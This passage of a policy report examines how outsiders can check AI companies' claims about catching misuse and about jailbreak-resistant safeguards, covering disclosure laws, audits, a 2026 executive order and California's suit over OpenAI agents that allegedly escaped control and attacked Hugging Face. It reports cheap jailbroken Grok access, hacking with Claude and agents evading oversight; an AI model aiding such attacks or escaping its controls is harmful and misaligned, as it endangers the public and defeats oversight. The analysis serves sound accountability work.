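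A company could estimate how many misused accounts it misses by checking its bans against accounts found by outsiders. Suppose security researchers independently find 20 misused accounts and the company has already banned 15 of them. That suggests it catches about 75% of misused accounts, so 900 correct bans would imply about 1,200 misused accounts in total. The company would overestimate the share it catches if careless criminals are easier for both it and the researchers to find. It could avoid this by hiring testers to imitate different kinds of attacker, then recording how many of their accounts it bans and how quickly.

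Outsiders already find cases that companies have missed. Anthropic investigated and banned accounts after the security firm Gambit reported an attack on the Mexican government, according to a news report reproduced in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026). A tip from the investigators All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Such tips are useful evidence about monitoring, but a few of them don't show how many other cases went unreported.

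### Who reports misuse

The security companies that publicise misuse also sell protection against it. ThreatDown is the business arm of Malwarebytes, and its article on Kriminal carries an advertisement warning readers that they have "six months to prepare". Cato sells network security. SecureWorld and SiliconANGLE asked executives at other security firms to comment on Kriminal, and those executives also have an interest in customers taking the threat seriously.

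Kriminal's code was public, so other researchers could check ThreatDown's evidence about Grok. ThreatDown's commercial motive therefore matters more where its conclusions go beyond that evidence. For example, ThreatDown wrote that access to "frontier AI capabilities" started at $12.99 a month, but it identified the models as Grok 3 or Grok 4, which were no longer at the frontier by August 2026.

Anthropic has its own reasons to emphasise the attackers it caught and the lack of hacking cases on its best-protected models. It shared technical traces from some cases, such as internet addresses, which other companies can compare with their own records. But outsiders can't examine the conversations or the cases Anthropic left out.

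The published cases support the claim that people could buy access to a jailbroken Grok cheaply, and that attackers did real damage with help from Claude models with weaker safeguards than Fable. They don't show that anyone got past Fable's filters to use its strongest hacking abilities. The ban counts show that companies remove many accounts, but not that they catch most misuse or catch it in time.

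## Government vetting, disclosure laws and audits

A company can publish a count of banned accounts without showing how much misuse it missed, and outsiders usually can't force it to disclose more unless a law lets them. In 2026 the US federal government relied mostly on voluntary cooperation, while California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed or applied laws that required some disclosure.

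### The June order and its classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

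Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes this as a month before public release, but the order's 30-day period precedes release to trusted partners, so the public could get access later than that.

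The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the framework as "voluntary in form" but also as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Ten days after the order was signed, the government used export controls to cut foreign nationals off from Claude Fable 5, which gave developers good reason to agree to voluntary requests.

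The order does little to help anyone check safeguard claims. The benchmark measures what a model can do, and the order doesn't call for any test of whether refusals or classifiers withstand attack. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and gave it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that there were 20 partners. According to The Next Web (2026), which also cites Bloomberg, the government approved access customer by customer, which went further than the order's voluntary framework. Quartz (2026) reports that the public rollout began on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

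This restriction is little evidence of OpenAI's caution, because OpenAI did not choose it. The company said in the same announcement that it believed in broad access and planned a general release within weeks. The request also does not show that officials had found Sol dangerous, since they asked for the delay while agencies were still evaluating the model.

The government does not appear to have published which tests it ran, how Sol scored or whether the safeguards were on. The preview began only 24 days into the 60-day period agencies had to develop the classified benchmark, so they may have used something else. The approval could mean that Sol's safeguards passed a hard test, or that officials found its hacking ability less worrying than they had expected. A customer can learn more from OpenAI's own description of its automated search for jailbreaks than from the government's approval.

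### What three disclosure laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is closely modeled on California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

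The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details how they can meet those duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that safeguards work | A published account of the company's approach and a summary of its assessments, with no set test | Much the same as California | The Act requires documented adversarial testing, and the code asks for safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks |
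| False or misleading statements | Forbidden if material, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | The attorney general can sue over false statements | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information |
| Outside testing | Not required, but the company must describe how it uses outside evaluators | Not required | The Commission can test a model itself, and the code asks for independent evaluators, with exceptions |
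| Redaction | Allowed for trade secrets, security and public safety, with a reason given | Allowed | The EU's AI Office gets a nearly complete report, and the public gets at most a summary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European rules come closest to requiring evidence that safeguards work, but most of that evidence goes to regulators. The code also lets a company skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. A company that hasn't signed the code must still meet the Act's duties but can do so in another way.

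California's ban on misleading statements applies most directly to companies' announcements. For example, Anthropic said that testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, but most of the hours it itemised were spent on a stand-in model. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, which would help it argue that it had acted in good faith. A company that made the same statement without disclosing the stand-in would have a weaker case.

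SB 53's ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon. The ban would not cover a false claim that a chatbot won't help with petty fraud, though ordinary consumer law might.

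A ban on misleading statements can also make companies vaguer, because a specific claim like "seven hours to a universal jailbreak" carries much more legal risk if it is wrong than a phrase like "robust protections". To prevent this, a law would have to specify what companies must report, such as the version tested, the testers' hours and access, and the definition of a successful attack. SB 53 doesn't go into that much detail.

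SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years. This helps investigators later, but readers still can't tell whether a redaction hides instructions for an attack or an embarrassing result.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In June the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal bill that was still pending in November.

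### An audit of the rules and a test of the safeguard

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. How much the audits reveal about safeguards will depend on whether auditors examine the models themselves or just the company's documents.

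A company's framework might promise 100 hours of red-teaming before each release and a fix for every serious finding. An auditor could read the testers' timesheets, check that each finding was fixed, and confirm that the company kept its promise. A skilled attacker might still break the released model in ten minutes because the company had hired weak testers. Another company might have an excellent classifier but fail its audit because an executive didn't sign a form.

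An audit can still catch problems that a red team can't, because a red team tests only the product it receives. An auditor can check whether customers got the version the red team tested, whether staff ignored warnings, and whether the company would withdraw a model if its repairs failed. The worked safety case above depended heavily on the developer's promise to repair jailbreaks within a month, which an auditor could compare with the dates of past repairs.

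The result also depends on how precisely the framework is written. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports an early argument of this kind, over whether OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor can check almost nothing about a promise of "appropriate safeguards", but can verify a promise of no universal jailbreak in 500 hours of expert testing on the release version, if someone runs or repeats the test.

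Models can also change a great deal between yearly audits. As SecureBio's tests showed, a model's refusal rate can change sharply within weeks. An auditor who visits in March can confirm how a company manages such changes, but can't vouch for the model on sale in October.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during its experiments, despite knowing the models could behave destructively. It also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, as the company admitted to the state.

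The case rests on two older laws that aren't specific to AI. One covers public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. The other, the Unfair Competition Law, covers misleading business statements. SB 53 doesn't appear on the complaint's title page, though the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state base a claim on the breach of another law.

A court would examine safeguards differently under each of the two claims. For the claim about misleading statements, it could compare OpenAI's public statements with its records. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. A judge could decide that dispute without determining how strong a test environment should be.

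The nuisance claim is harder because the court would have to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable. Experts might testify about how easily OpenAI could have isolated the agents, which alarms its staff should have noticed, and how much the tests benefited the public. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other companies' practices are evidence of what is reasonable, but they wouldn't necessarily excuse OpenAI, since a whole industry can be careless.

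A court can also demand more than earlier investigators got. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state can now ask a judge to order fuller answers, and experts can study sensitive records under a confidentiality order. The judge would settle disputes over redactions, whereas OpenAI could redact what the outside investigators published in August. These records might finally let someone test OpenAI's claim that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack.

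*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the harm, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the fines would come to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one misleading statement for each of a million customers, they could reach $2.5 billion.

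These are still allegations, and the case could settle before a court rules on them. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in a California court over the attack. The state's complaint is about safeguards during internal testing, and the state acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models. But the same approach could work against a company that advertised a strong refusal safeguard while its own red team was breaking it within minutes.

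### Whether to make outside testing compulsory

Under voluntary arrangements, a company can deny testers access to a model, as Anthropic reportedly did to AISI with Mythos 5.1. It can also release a model before testers have checked its final safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. And it can refuse to let them test a version without classifiers, which can indefinitely hide a weakness like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

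A statutory right of access would also make testers more independent, because they would no longer need the company to invite them back.

The objections are mostly practical. Skilled testers are scarce, and the 3,000 hours of testing in the earlier example would take ten of them seven and a half weeks at 40 hours a week. They would have to start again after every substantial change to the safeguards. Delaying each release for that long would also delay repairs and keep better tools from defenders. Adding testers would give more people access to unprotected models and hazardous results.

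Compulsory testing could also give officials power that they misuse. The government's order against Fable 5 rested on evidence that outsiders still can't examine, and secret tests that can block a release could lead to more such disputes. If lawmakers set a fixed pass mark instead, companies would train their models to reach it, and a pass might reassure people more than it should.

Most of these objections apply to a test that a company must pass before release. They are much weaker against a rule requiring companies to give qualified outsiders the release version, with safeguards on and off, and to let them publish how many hours they spent and what they broke. A company could still release a model that did badly, as OpenAI was free to do with GPT-5.5. But customers would know the result, and an attorney general could compare it with what the company had told customers.
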